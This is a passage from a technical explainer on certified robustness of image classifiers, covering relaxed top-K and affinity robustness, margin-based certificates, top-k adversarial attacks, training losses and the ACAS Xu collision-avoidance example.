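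The guarantee depends heavily on K. If K equals the number of labels, the top-K set contains every label at every input, so it never changes. Any network, even an untrained one, is then RTK robust everywhere, with a rejection rate of zero and a set that always includes the true label, so the certificate is uninformative. With only two labels, RTK robustness offers no useful relaxation, because K = 1 is strict robustness and every network satisfies K = 2.

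Values of K just below the number of labels can be almost as weak. With ten labels, a stable top-nine set shows only that the same label stays in last place. A low rejection rate therefore means little without the value of K and the sizes of the certified sets. Leino and Fredrikson used K = 3 for satellite photographs in ten classes, and K = 5 for Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

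### One k for the whole ball

The formula in the published definition doesn't quite match this description. It reads, in words:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, there is some k ≤ K such that F^k(x) = F^k(x′).

Here the choice of k comes after the choice of x′, so different perturbed inputs may use different values of k. The description above needs the opposite order:

there is some k ≤ K such that, for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, F^k(x) = F^k(x′).

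A three-label example shows that the first version is weaker. The inputs are points on a line, with x at t = 0 and ε = 1.5, and the logits are A = 1 + t, B = 0 and C = t − 1. Then A leads B by 1 + t, and B leads C by 1 − t.

| t | Ranking | Top-1 set | Top-2 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | B, A, C | {B} | {A, B} |
| 0 | A, B, C | {A} | {A, B} |
| 1.5 | A, C, B | {A} | {A, C} |

When t is above −1, A ranks first, so k = 1 satisfies the formula. When t is below 1, A and B are the top two, so k = 2 satisfies it. Together these ranges cover the whole ball, so the published formula holds for K = 2. But B replaces A in first place at one end of the ball, and C replaces B in second place at the other, so neither the top-1 set nor the top-2 set stays the same throughout the ball.

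The weaker version still guarantees that the predicted label stays in the top K, because every top-k set at x contains that label. In the example, A never drops below second place. This is the single-label guarantee that Leino and Fredrikson had rejected as unsatisfactory, applied to the predicted label.

Only the formula contains this slip. The surrounding text describes a set of labels that remains invariant, and the appendix proof fixes one k at x and shows that its top-k set is the same at every x′ in the ball. Their certifier would also reject the example, because each lead is 1 at x and can shrink by 1.5. The inputs their networks accept therefore have the stronger property. The formula for affinity robustness puts its conditions in the same order, and its proof also fixes one set for the whole ball. From here on, both terms have the stronger meaning.

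The proof also assumes that no two logits are equal, and the certificate can be wrong when they are. Leino and Fredrikson define F^k(x) as all labels whose logit is at least the k-th highest. If labels A, B, C and D have logits 5, 5, 5 and 0, then F^1(x) contains A, B and C. All three lead D by 5, so the test for k = 1 succeeds, although a tiny perturbation could leave A alone in first place and so change F^1. The three labels do stay above D, but this is top-3 robustness, so the certificate gives the wrong k. Exact ties should be rare, and a certifier can avoid the error by checking that F^k(x) has exactly k members.

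### Nested sets in place of a gap

Under strict robustness, accepted inputs with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart. The midpoint argument behind that result also gives the corresponding rule for RTK robustness. Suppose a classifier accepts x₁ with the stable set S₁ of k₁ labels, and x₂ with the stable set S₂ of k₂ labels, where k₁ ≤ k₂. Suppose also that the inputs are at most 2ε apart, that their midpoint m is a valid input, and that no two logits are equal at m.

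1. The midpoint lies within ε of both inputs, so both certificates cover it.
2. The certificate at x₁ gives F^k₁(m) = S₁, and the certificate at x₂ gives F^k₂(m) = S₂.
3. S₁ and S₂ are therefore the first k₁ and the first k₂ labels of a single ranking, the one at m.
4. The first k₁ labels of a ranking are always among its first k₂, so S₁ ⊆ S₂.

So accepted inputs within 2ε of each other must have nested sets. If K = 1, each set has one label, so nested sets are equal and this condition reduces to the strict rule.

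Under the new rule, an input with the set {highway} can lie right next to one with {highway, pasture}, which can lie right next to one with {pasture}. A series of images can therefore change gradually from highways to pastures without the classifier rejecting any of them. Inputs with {highway} and inputs with {pasture} must still be more than 2ε apart, but the classifier can output both labels for the inputs in between.

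An RTK classifier must reject some inputs where more than K labels meet. If A, B and C have nearly equal top scores, no single label or pair of labels is stable, so an RT2 classifier has to reject the input. An RT3 classifier can accept it with the set {A, B, C}. Inputs whose sets overlap without one containing the other, such as {A, B} and {A, C}, must also be more than 2ε apart, although inputs with the set {A} or {A, B, C} can lie between them.

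The assumption about the midpoint is harmless for photographs. Averaging two images pixel by pixel gives another image, and a Lipschitz certificate covers it even if some pixel values fall between the usual 256 levels. The assumption can fail for data such as yes-or-no answers on a form, because the average of two valid inputs may be invalid and a certificate may cover only valid inputs.

### What an attacker can still change

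An attacker can reorder the labels inside a stable set. In a random sample of CIFAR-100 images that Leino and Fredrikson's network classified correctly, one image had the certified set {keyboard, snake}. The certificate doesn't rule out an attack that changes the top label from one to the other, so a program needs to receive the whole set, not just the top label.

Protecting the order as well requires top-k robustness for every k from 1 to K. If the first label, the first two and so on all stay the same, so does the label in each place in the ranking. For K above 1, this is more demanding than strict robustness. Jia and colleagues list certified robustness for top-k rankings as future work.

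An attacker can also change which of the nested sets the classifier reports. Suppose the logits are 5, 3.5, 1 and 0, and gaps can again change by at most 1. A leads by 1.5, so the classifier reports {A}. A perturbation within ε might change the logits to 4.6, 3.9, 1 and 0. A is still first, as the certificate guaranteed, but its lead is now only 0.7, which is too small to certify {A} at the perturbed input. The classifier therefore reports {A, B}, the smallest stable set there.

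The nesting rule limits this kind of attack. Any two perturbed versions of an image lie at most 2ε apart, so all the sets an attacker can obtain from it must be nested. If the original set is {highway, pasture}, an attacker may be able to narrow it to {highway} on one image and to {pasture} on another, but can never have both options on the same image. The attacker also can't change the set to {river}.

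Even narrowing a set can be dangerous. If the scanner's set for a bag is {knife, laptop}, an attacker may be able to reduce it to {laptop}, and an alarm that searches the reported set for "knife" will not go off. The alarm should search the top K labels, certified or not. The original stable set has at most K labels, and all of them stay in the top K throughout the ball, so "knife" will be among them. An attacker can also look for a perturbed input that has no stable set, which forces the classifier to return ⊥.

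### Attacks on top-k predictions

Without certificates, a list of several labels gives only limited protection. Attacks designed to change the top label can make such a list look safer than it is, because they often stop as soon as the true label drops to second place. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) introduces kFool, an attack that tries to push the true label out of the top k. It approximates the decision boundaries around an image as flat surfaces and moves towards the k nearest ones at once. In an example with k = 5, kFool removes the true label from the top five, while two older attacks, DeepFool and FGSM, leave it there.

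An attacker doesn't need access to the network's internals. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-50, a standard image network, using only the probabilities it returned for each query. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one test, the attack had to push the true label out of the top K, with up to 30,000 queries per image. In another, it had to replace the top K with K chosen wrong labels in any order, with up to 40,000 queries. Distances are measured in ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

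| K | True label pushed out, distance 1 | True label pushed out, distance 2 | Chosen labels installed, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 93.9% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 92.6% | 63.4% |

The attack gets harder as K grows, but at distance 2 it still removes the true label from the top four for more than 90% of images. Each image has 150,528 pixel values, so a change of length 2 spread evenly across them shifts each value by little more than one step out of 256.

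These results imply that at most 7.4% of the images can be RT4 robust for this network at distance 2. The network had classified the original images correctly, so the true label was in every top-k set. Pushing it out of the top four therefore changes the sets for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 at once. The actual share may be below 7.4%, because RT4 robustness also fails if changing each of the four sets takes a different perturbation.

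In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker picks K wrong labels and tries to make them the network's top K predictions in a chosen order. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) first proposed this goal. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a tool that sorts mammograms by cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay treatment could replace "very high risk" with the sequence "moderate", "low", "minimal", which looks more plausible than a jumbled list.

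The attack must give the first chosen label a higher logit than the second, the second a higher logit than the third, and so on, and the last a higher logit than every label the attacker did not choose. QuadAttacK exploits the linearity of a network's last layer. It finds the smallest change to that layer's input that satisfies all these inequalities, adjusts the image to produce that change, and repeats. With full access to ResNet-50 and 60 steps per image, it made ten randomly chosen labels the top ten, in the required order, in 99.8% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for the 2019 method. With more computation, the average change to the image for ten labels had a length of 1.94, not much more than the 1.44 that QuadAttacK needed for a single label in a shorter run.

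*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents a later attack, RisingAttacK, which searches for the smallest change directly in the image. For ten labels, it succeeded in over 99% of attempts on each of four networks. For thirty labels, its success rate ranged from 41% to 95%, with average changes between 7 and 15 in length. The experimental set-up also affects such rates. At K = 20 and 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded against ResNet-50 in 25% of attempts in the 2023 experiments and 83% in the 2025 experiments, which used different pretrained weights.

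## Certifying a label set from logit margins

Attacks such as QuadAttacK can replace all ten of a network's top labels, so anyone who relies on a list of labels needs a proof that the list is stable. Leino and Fredrikson obtain one by extending the strict test behind GloRo Nets, which compares the top label with every other label. Their test compares every label in the top-k set with every label outside it and ignores the order within the set.

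### From the margin of a label to the margin of a set

Take a label j in the top-k set. Its margin is its logit minus the highest level that any label outside the set could reach relative to it:

m_j^k(x) = f_j(x) − the largest value of f_i(x) + ε·K_ji over all labels i outside F^k(x).

If this is positive, no outside label can overtake j anywhere in the ε-ball. The set is only as secure as its weakest member, so the margin of the set is the smallest of these values:

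m^k(x) = the smallest m_j^k(x) over all labels j in F^k(x).

A positive m^k proves top-k robustness. RTK robustness needs only one stable set, so the last step takes the largest set margin:

m(x) = the largest m^k(x) for k from 1 to K.

This calculation uses K = 2 and the logits from the example in the first section (A = 5, B = 4.8, C = 2 and D = 1), with ε·K_ji = 1 for every pair.

| k | Top-k set | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of the set |
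|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} | 5 − 5.8 = −0.8 | | −0.8 |
| 2 | {A, B} | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4.8 − 3 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

So m = 1.8. An RTK GloRo Net keeps the original logits and adds an output for rejection:

f_⊥(x) = the top logit − m(x).

Here the rejection output is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, which is lower than the top logit of 5, so the network accepts the input and certifies {A, B}. With K = 1, m would be −0.8 and the rejection output 5.8, as in the strict GloRo Net that rejected this input. The certificate for {A, B} would still hold for an ε up to 2.8 times as large.

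The smallest stable set does not always have the largest margin. For the logits 5, 3, 2.5 and 0 from the previous section, with K = 3, the set margins are 1 for {A}, −0.5 for {A, B} and 1.5 for {A, B, C}. The largest margin determines whether to accept the input, but to find the most informative answer, a program has to start at k = 1 and stop at the first positive margin, which here gives {A}.

When the constants K_ji differ between pairs, the test has to cover every pair of one label inside the set and one outside, not just the gap between places k and k + 1. In the first example, suppose that ε·K is 4 for the pair B and D but still 1 for every other pair. B's lead of 2.8 over C is safe, but its lead of 3.8 over D is not, even though D ranks below C.

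### Why an accepted input is robust

Leino and Fredrikson prove that whenever ⊥ is not the highest output, the network is RTK robust at that input. The proof has five steps:

1. Since ⊥ is not the highest output, the top logit exceeds the top logit minus m(x). So m(x) is positive.
2. m(x) is the largest of the K set margins, so at least one of them is positive. Call its position k*.
3. The margin m^k* is a minimum over the whole set. For every label j in the set and every label i outside it, f_j(x) − f_i(x) is therefore larger than ε·K_ji.
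4. Now move to any x′ within ε of x. The lead of j over i shrinks by at most ε·K_ji, so f_j(x′) is still larger than f_i(x′).
5. At x′, each of the k* labels in the set still outranks every label outside it. They are therefore the top k* labels at x′ too.

Step 2 fixes k* before step 4 introduces x′, so the same label set applies to every point in the ball. As before, the proof assumes that no two logits are equal and that the K_ji are true upper bounds.

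### What the check costs

A strict GloRo Net already needs a constant for every pair of labels, because any label may rank first. The set certificate uses the same constants, of which there are 19,900 for 200 labels.

Certifying each new input then requires running one forward pass, sorting the logits and doing some subtractions. With 200 labels and K = 5, there are 985 pairs to compare. These comparisons add almost nothing to the total computation, since the first layer alone of the network that Leino and Fredrikson used for Tiny-ImageNet performs roughly seven million multiplications.

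Methods that analyse the network afresh for every input are much slower. In the strict setting, Leino and colleagues found that the certifier KW took about 42 minutes to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while a GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds. KW uses convex relaxation, which replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler, larger one.

### Training when any k will do

A network with ordinary training rarely has margins wide enough to certify, so the training objective has to encourage wider ones. This is simple for strict robustness, where, for example, a hinge loss can penalise the network whenever the correct label's margin is below a target.

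RTK robustness holds when at least one gap is wide enough, whether it comes after first place, second place, or any later place up to K. Training for all of these gaps would impose a stronger condition than strict robustness, and training for the gap at one fixed k would suit only images with exactly k good labels. Leino and Fredrikson see this as the main obstacle to writing a simple margin loss for RTK robustness.

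The rejection output avoids the problem because m already includes the choice of k. The set with the widest margin determines f_⊥, and lowering f_⊥ widens that margin further. k can differ between images and change during training.

The simplest objective is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the recorded label. Softmax computes each probability by raising e to the power of each output and dividing by the total. Because ⊥ takes a share of the probability but is never the recorded label, a high f_⊥ raises the loss.

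The table shows this effect for the example with logits 5, 4.8, 2 and 1 when the recorded label is A. The last column gives the rate at which the loss grows as B's logit rises, with the Lipschitz constants held fixed. Training pushes B's logit down harder when this rate is larger.

| Network | Rejection output | Loss | Downward push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without ⊥ | none | 0.63 | 0.43 |
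| Strict GloRo Net | 5.8 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| RT2 GloRo Net | 3.2 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The strict network's rejection output is B's logit plus 1, so training can lower it by pushing B down. In the RT2 network the rejection output is A − (B − C − 1), which falls when B rises or C drops. Penalising rejection therefore tends to keep B close to A and push C away from both. Cross-entropy still pushes B down overall, because it counts only the recorded label as correct. RTK training thus relaxes the robustness requirement without changing the usual accuracy requirement.

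Rewarding the widest margin can also favour larger sets than necessary. If labels A, B, C and D have logits 5, 3, 2.5 and 0 and K = 3, the penalty acts on the gap between C and D, although {A} already has a certificate. Only the accuracy part of the loss still widens A's lead. If K equals the number of labels, the largest set contains every label, so ⊥ can never be the output and the penalty disappears.

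### The TRADES variant

Leino and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from a loss modelled on TRADES, a training method that weighs correct predictions against stable ones. The original TRADES uses an attack to look for harmful perturbations and so may miss the worst one. The GloRo version uses the rejection output, which errs in the other direction because it rests on an upper bound. Its loss is

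L = cross-entropy of the plain network + λ · (divergence between the outputs with and without ⊥),

where λ sets the weight of robustness, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

This loss is closer to plain cross-entropy than it looks. Let q be the probability that softmax gives to ⊥. Adding ⊥ multiplies every other probability by 1 − q, so the divergence of the GloRo Net's distribution from the plain network's is simply −ln(1 − q). The cross-entropy of the GloRo Net is the cross-entropy of the plain network plus this same term. Setting λ = 1 therefore gives back plain cross-entropy, and other values change only the weight of the rejection penalty. (The published formula has the two distributions in the opposite order. Under the usual convention the divergence would then be infinite, because the plain network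 gives ⊥ no probability at all.)

In the RT2 example q is about 0.08, and the penalty is 0.08 at λ = 1 and 0.84 at λ = 10. Leino and Fredrikson trained all their RTK networks with this loss and raised λ as training went on:

- For EuroSAT, the satellite photographs in ten classes, λ went from 1.0 to 1.2.
- For CIFAR-100, λ started at 0.01 and reached 1.2 halfway through training.
- For Tiny-ImageNet, λ started at 1 and reached 10 halfway through.

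A low starting value lets the network learn to classify before the penalty for rejection takes effect. Some of the networks that may certify only certain named sets were trained with plain cross-entropy.

As in a strict GloRo Net, the Lipschitz constants are part of training. To save time, Leino and Fredrikson ran only two rounds of power iteration on each batch of images. This may make the constants too low, which is harmless during training as long as the certifier later uses true upper bounds, so they ran the iteration to convergence before testing.

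### 1-Lipschitz networks

Many later networks limit their sensitivity by construction. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the whole vector of logits never moves further than the input does. Designers achieve this layer by layer, for instance with orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths.

The set certificate carries over directly, given the right allowance for the change in the gap between two logits. Leino and Fredrikson give this allowance as ε, which is too small in the ℓ2 norm. For example, a network might return its two inputs unchanged as its logits. At the input (1.2, 0), the gap is 1.2, but a perturbation of length 1 can move the input to about (0.49, 0.71), where the other label has the larger logit. A perturbation can lower one logit and raise the other at the same time, so the gap can change by up to √2·ε, or about 1.41 here. Brau and colleagues use √2·ε in their certificate. *Fast and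 Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies the label of each pixel with a general formula that gives the same allowance for the ℓ2 norm and 2ε for the L∞ norm.

With the same allowance for every pair, the set margin becomes very simple:

m^k(x) = the k-th highest logit − the next highest logit − √2·ε.

A certifier then needs only K subtractions after sorting the logits. The allowance of ε would be correct only if the difference between each pair of logits changed at a rate of at most 1, and the same bound on the logit vector as a whole does not guarantee this.

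Training needs more care than certification. Developers usually train 1-Lipschitz networks with losses that increase the correct label's margin over the others. EMMA, one of the newer losses that Brau and colleagues describe, focuses on the margin over the runner-up. For an image of a highway crossing a pasture, the runner-up may also be correct, so the loss would work against the relaxation. Leino and Fredrikson expect their rejection output to work for networks with orthogonal layers without a redesigned loss.

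### Interval and convex bounds

Another family of verifiers bounds the outputs for one input at a time. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which starts with an interval for each pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes layer by layer an interval that must contain each later value. This suits the L∞ norm, for which Leino and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound tends to be loose.

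The result is a lower and an upper bound on each logit. A label set is stable if the smallest lower bound inside it exceeds the largest upper bound outside it. Suppose each logit in the running example can move by 0.5 in either direction.

| Label | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The bounds certify {A, B}, because A and B stay at or above 4.3 and C and D stay at or below 2.5. They can't certify {A} alone, because B might reach 5.3 while A falls to 4.5.

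Leino and Fredrikson expected interval and convex methods to need several passes through the network to check RTK robustness. For intervals this seems too pessimistic, since one set of bounds works for every k. Bounding each logit separately gives looser margins than necessary, as it did with Lipschitz constants, but a verifier can bound the difference between two logits directly from the intervals that enter the last layer. This still takes only one pass through the earlier layers. Convex methods such as KW do need extra computation, because they calculate a separate bound for each pair of labels. With 200 labels, a strict check needs 199 such bounds and an RT5 check needs 985.

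Training is the harder part, because the usual interval losses take the correct label's worst case against each rival and cannot leave k open. In principle, the same rejection output could solve this too. Only step 4 of the proof uses Lipschitz constants, and interval bounds on the differences could replace them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) combines interval bounds with extra outputs, but those outputs detect attacked inputs rather than certify sets of labels.

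### Deterministic certificates for several labels since 2024

No paper from 2024 to 2026 appears to use interval or convex bounds to certify RTK robustness itself or to train for it. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) presents the nearest deterministic method. An analyst first groups labels that can tolerably be confused with one another. The verifier then bounds the outputs, discards every label that can't rank first, and checks whether the remaining labels are all in one group.

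One example is a robot that reads road signs. The output for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the output for "yield" between 2 and 4. The intervals overlap, so a fast verifier can only return "unknown". A complete verifier would split the set of perturbed images into smaller and smaller pieces until it had an answer, which can take exponentially many steps. If both signs belong to a group of safety-critical signs, the verifier can immediately report that the prediction stays in that group. The problem remains NP-hard in the worst case. On networks for CIFAR-10, the method found inputs that standard verification counts as failures even though every possible error stays within a tolerated group.

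This guarantee is weaker than one that the top-k set is stable. Suppose the output for "50 mph" lies between 0 and 1.5. Then "50 mph" can never rank first, because the output for "yield" is always at least 2, so the top label must be "stop" or "yield". But "50 mph" may overtake "stop" for second place, which would change the top-two set. That wouldn't affect a robot that acts only on the top label, but it might affect a program that reads the top two labels as a list.

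Two recent methods also return something broader than one label. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies "human" when the predicted label varies between "rider" and "person" across noisy copies of an image, but its guarantee is probabilistic. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a verifier's output bounds to build label sets that contain the true label at a stated rate.

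CostCert, the method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, gives a deterministic top-k certificate against patch attacks. It makes many copies of an image, hides a different part of each, and counts the label predicted for each copy as a vote. A patch can affect only the votes from copies in which it is visible. Suppose that "panda" gets 9 votes, "dog" 4 and "cat" 4, and that a patch controls 3 of the panda votes. Panda keeps 6 votes, and the attacker can reassign only 3. Raising both dog and cat to 6 would take 4, so panda stays in the top two. Earlier methods cannot certify this because they compare panda with each rival separately, which allows both rivals to reach 7 and panda to drop to third. CostCert certifies the top-two result if it also holds for every other position of the patch.

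For patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert's certified accuracy was as high as 57.3%, while that of the older PatchGuard was zero. CostCert protects only the true label, as does the smoothing certificate of Jia and colleagues. An RTK certificate also compares labels in pairs, but this does not make it overestimate the attacker, because one outside label overtaking one member is enough to change the set.

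## Affinity robustness: naming the labels that may be confused

An RTK certificate limits how many labels can swap ranks but not which ones, so {keyboard, snake} is as acceptable as {highway, pasture}. Under affinity robustness, the second relaxation by Leino and Fredrikson, the designer of a classifier lists in advance the groups of labels that may be confused, called affinity sets. The classifier may answer with several labels only if they all belong to the same set.

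### The restricted margin

Let 𝒮 be the collection of affinity sets. A classifier is affinity robust at x if there is some k, and some affinity set S in 𝒮, such that F^k(x) ⊆ S and, for every x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F^k(x) = F^k(x′).

The certified set may be smaller than S. For example, if an affinity set contains five kinds of tree, a stable pair such as {oak, maple} qualifies.

Certification uses the same set margins m^k as before, but counts only some of them:

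m(𝒮, x) = the largest m^k(x) over those k for which F^k(x) lies inside one affinity set.

The rejection output is again the top logit minus this margin. For example, suppose the logits are 5 for A, 4.8 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, and ε·K_ji = 1 for every pair. One designer allows confusion only between A and B, and another allows it only between A and C. In both cases, each remaining label is in its own set.

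| k | Top-k set | Margin of the set | Counts if A and B may be confused | Counts if A and C may be confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} | −0.8 | yes | yes |
| 2 | {A, B} | 1.8 | yes | no |

For the first designer, the margin is 1.8, and the network accepts the input with the set {A, B}, as the RT2 network did. The second designer allows A to be confused with C, which doesn't help an input that lies between A and B, so only k = 1 counts. The margin is then −0.8, and the network returns ⊥, as the strict GloRo Net did.

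The proof is the same as for RTK robustness, with one added step. If the margin is positive, there is a particular k whose top-k set stays the same throughout the ball. That set lies inside an affinity set at x, so it also does at every other point in the ball. Leino and Fredrikson store the sets as rows of bits, which lets a program check quickly whether one contains another.

In affinity robustness, every label is usually assumed to belong to at least one affinity set. If "forest" belonged to none, no top-k set could fit inside an affinity set when "forest" ranks first, because every top-k set contains the top label. The network would then have to reject even the clearest picture of a forest. Adding the set {forest} solves the problem.

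### Between strict and RTK robustness

If every affinity set holds a single label, affinity robustness is the same as strict robustness. If the collection includes every possible group of K labels, affinity robustness is the same as RTK robustness. Other collections define a property between these two. A strictly robust input is also affinity robust, provided its label has an affinity set, and an affinity robust input is also RTK robust, with K equal to the size of the largest affinity set.

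If a single affinity set contains every label, the guarantee is trivial, just as RTK robustness is trivial when K equals the number of labels. Readers therefore need the list of affinity sets to interpret a rejection rate under affinity robustness.

Affinity sets can overlap, but the confusion they allow is not transitive. With the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, the classifier may confuse A with B or B with C, but not A with C.

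### Protection against targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label that the attacker chose. Affinity robustness allows some label changes within an affinity set but blocks every targeted attack whose target is outside it. If a photograph has the certified set {highway, pasture}, no perturbation within ε can make the model label it "river".

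The idea of guaranteeing safety against some labels but not others is older. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) defines targeted robustness for a region of inputs and one wrong label, which the network must not give to any input in the region. In the paper's example, a car's network must never classify a green traffic light as red or a red one as green, but classifying green as yellow may be tolerable.

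Affinity robustness requires more than keeping labels outside the group from coming first. Suppose the logits are A 5, B 4.2 and C 3.5, perturbations within the ball can change the gap between any two logits by at most 1, and A and B may be confused. C trails A by 1.5, so the top label is A or B throughout the ball. But A leads B by only 0.8, and B leads C by only 0.7, so neither {A} nor {A, B} can be certified. The affinity classifier therefore rejects the input, even though no targeted attack for C can succeed. For a program that acts only on the top label, the weaker check by Marzari and colleagues would be enough.

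### Where the sets come from

Some datasets come with ready-made groups. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 superclasses of five related classes each. ImageNet's classes come from a tree of concepts, which a designer can cut at any height, for example low to group similar breeds of dog or high to put dogs and cats together.

Groups based on meaning do not always match the classes that are hard for a network to distinguish. CIFAR-100 puts sharks under fish and dolphins under aquatic mammals, so a classifier that uses these superclasses must distinguish the two. But they can look very similar in an image 32 pixels wide, and an RT5 network, which is not restricted to the superclasses, certified one image with the set {shark, dolphin, whale, seal}.

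For the EuroSAT satellite photographs, Leino and Fredrikson chose affinity sets by looking at the images. Their first collection has one set for each class, made up of that class, "highway" and "river". Roads and rivers can cross almost any kind of land, so an image often fits one of these labels as well as another. Narrow rivers and roads also look alike at 64 × 64 pixels. The second collection also allows "annual crop" and "permanent crop" to be confused, because they often look similar.

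These choices are not equally well founded. If a river merely looks like a highway, the label "highway" is still wrong. That mistake may be acceptable for land-use statistics, but not for planning where trucks can drive.

### Similar labels with different consequences

The label pairs that would gain most from an affinity set tend to look alike. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained a digit classifier to resist all errors equally and then checked each pair of digits. Only 0.26% of the 1s lacked a proof that they could not be misread as a 9, while about 10% of the 9s lacked a proof that they could not be misread as a 4. A designer who wants higher certified accuracy would therefore start by grouping 4 and 9, but on a cheque that would let an attacker turn 400 into 900.

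The same problem is more serious in a skin-lesion classifier. An early melanoma can look like a harmless mole. If the two labels share an affinity set for that reason, the certificate rules out a switch to any third label but allows one from "melanoma" to "mole", which could delay treatment for cancer.

A better test is whether one action is acceptable for every label in the set. Two cancers that both require a biopsy pass this test. A mole and a melanoma pass only if the clinic refers every patient with the answer {mole, melanoma} to a doctor. But the clinic would presumably also refer patients when the classifier returns ⊥, so the affinity set would help very little.

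Another limitation is that an affinity set permits confusion in both directions. In the traffic-light example, {green, yellow} permits a switch from green to yellow, which makes a car slow down needlessly, but also one from yellow to green, which makes it drive on when it should prepare to stop. The designer can reduce the danger by programming the car to treat {green, yellow} as yellow, provided that the car receives the whole set.

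Affinity sets also change what the network learns. As in the RT2 example, the rejection penalty can allow a near tie between two labels in the same set. Grouping two labels may therefore make the network confuse them more often, even with no attacker. This is another reason to group only labels that lead to the same action.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs include the distance to another aircraft, that aircraft's position and heading, and the speeds of both. It gives one of five advisories: hard left, left, clear of conflict (no turn needed), right or hard right.

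Leino and Fredrikson made each pair of neighbouring advisories an affinity set, which gives four sets. A certificate may leave open whether the advisory is "left" or "hard left", but not whether it is "left" or "right". This prevents the attack described earlier, which alternates left and right turns.

The ACAS Xu data are not public, so they generated random inputs within the normal range of each variable and labelled them with a publicly available ACAS Xu network. They estimated that the closest two inputs with different labels were about 0.02 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Strict robustness requires a distance of 2ε between such inputs, so they set ε to 0.01. They then trained an affinity GloRo Net with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Over ten runs, its average certified accuracy was 74.9% and its rejection rate 19.5%. Its accuracy without certification was 85.8%.

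The remaining 5.6% of inputs were certified but wrong, meaning the answer differed from that of the network that supplied the labels. The experiment did not test whether the advisories would have prevented a collision. It also had no strict GloRo Net for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the affinity sets helped.

The choice of ε is also somewhat arbitrary. The labeling network switches between advisories at its decision boundaries, so a larger random sample would contain closer pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary, and the same procedure would have given a smaller ε. The distance also combines lengths, angles and speeds, so its physical meaning depends on how each variable is scaled.

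Neighbouring advisories can have very different consequences. The set {left, clear of conflict} allows an attacker to replace an instruction to turn with the message that no turn is needed. The sets {hard left, left} and {right, hard right} are easier to justify because the advisories in each share a common action, a turn in the same direction. "Clear of conflict" should probably have a set of its own.

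### The earlier formal method

DeepSafe tries to prove that an existing network is safe in certain regions. It groups inputs with known labels into clusters and splits the clusters until each has a single label. The centre of a cluster and the average distance of its members from that centre define a region. For each wrong label in turn, a program called Reluplex then searches the region for an input whose score for that label is at least as high as its score for the right one. If no such input exists, the region is safe against that label.

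Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one of the 45 networks in a proposed version of ACAS Xu. They checked the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 regions safe against every wrong label. It proved another nine safe against some wrong labels but ran out of time on the others. It reached no result for three regions and found counterexamples in six. A later account, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), reports 177 regions proved safe in total, 125 against every wrong label and 52 only against specific ones.

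The proofs cover only part of each cluster. The clusters are ℓ2 balls, but Reluplex cannot handle the ℓ2 norm, so it searched the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all variables. With five variables, the ℓ1 ball fills only about 5% of the ℓ2 ball.

Experts confirmed that some of the counterexamples were real errors. The four that Gopinath and colleagues illustrate include a hard left in place of a hard right, and a hard right in place of "clear of conflict". In all four, the two advisories are at least two steps apart on the scale, so the affinity sets would not have allowed any of them. Yet the experts judged these four to be borderline cases of little importance. So the harm of confusing two labels can depend on the situation as well as on the labels, and a fixed list of affinity sets cannot express this.

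Leino and Fredrikson compare their results with the 2018 conference version of DeepSafe. They report that it timed out after 12 hours on 16% of points and took an average of 7.6 hours for each point it certified. A GloRo Net can certify a whole batch of inputs in milliseconds.

They call the 16% comparable to their own rejection rate of 19.5%, but also explain why the two figures measure different things. DeepSafe searched for the distance within which each point was safe and reported the average distance, so the share of points that would have passed at ε = 0.01 is unknown. The 16% is also only a lower bound on DeepSafe's failure rate.

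DeepSafe checked a network designed for the collision-avoidance system, whereas Leino and Fredrikson trained a new one whose structure and training make certification easy. Their certificates do not apply to the original network. An engineer who has to approve an existing network still needs a method like DeepSafe, but one who is free to replace the network can get certificates almost instantly. Reluplex can also produce a counterexample, but a GloRo Net that rejects an input does not provide one.

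### Cost-sensitive robustness

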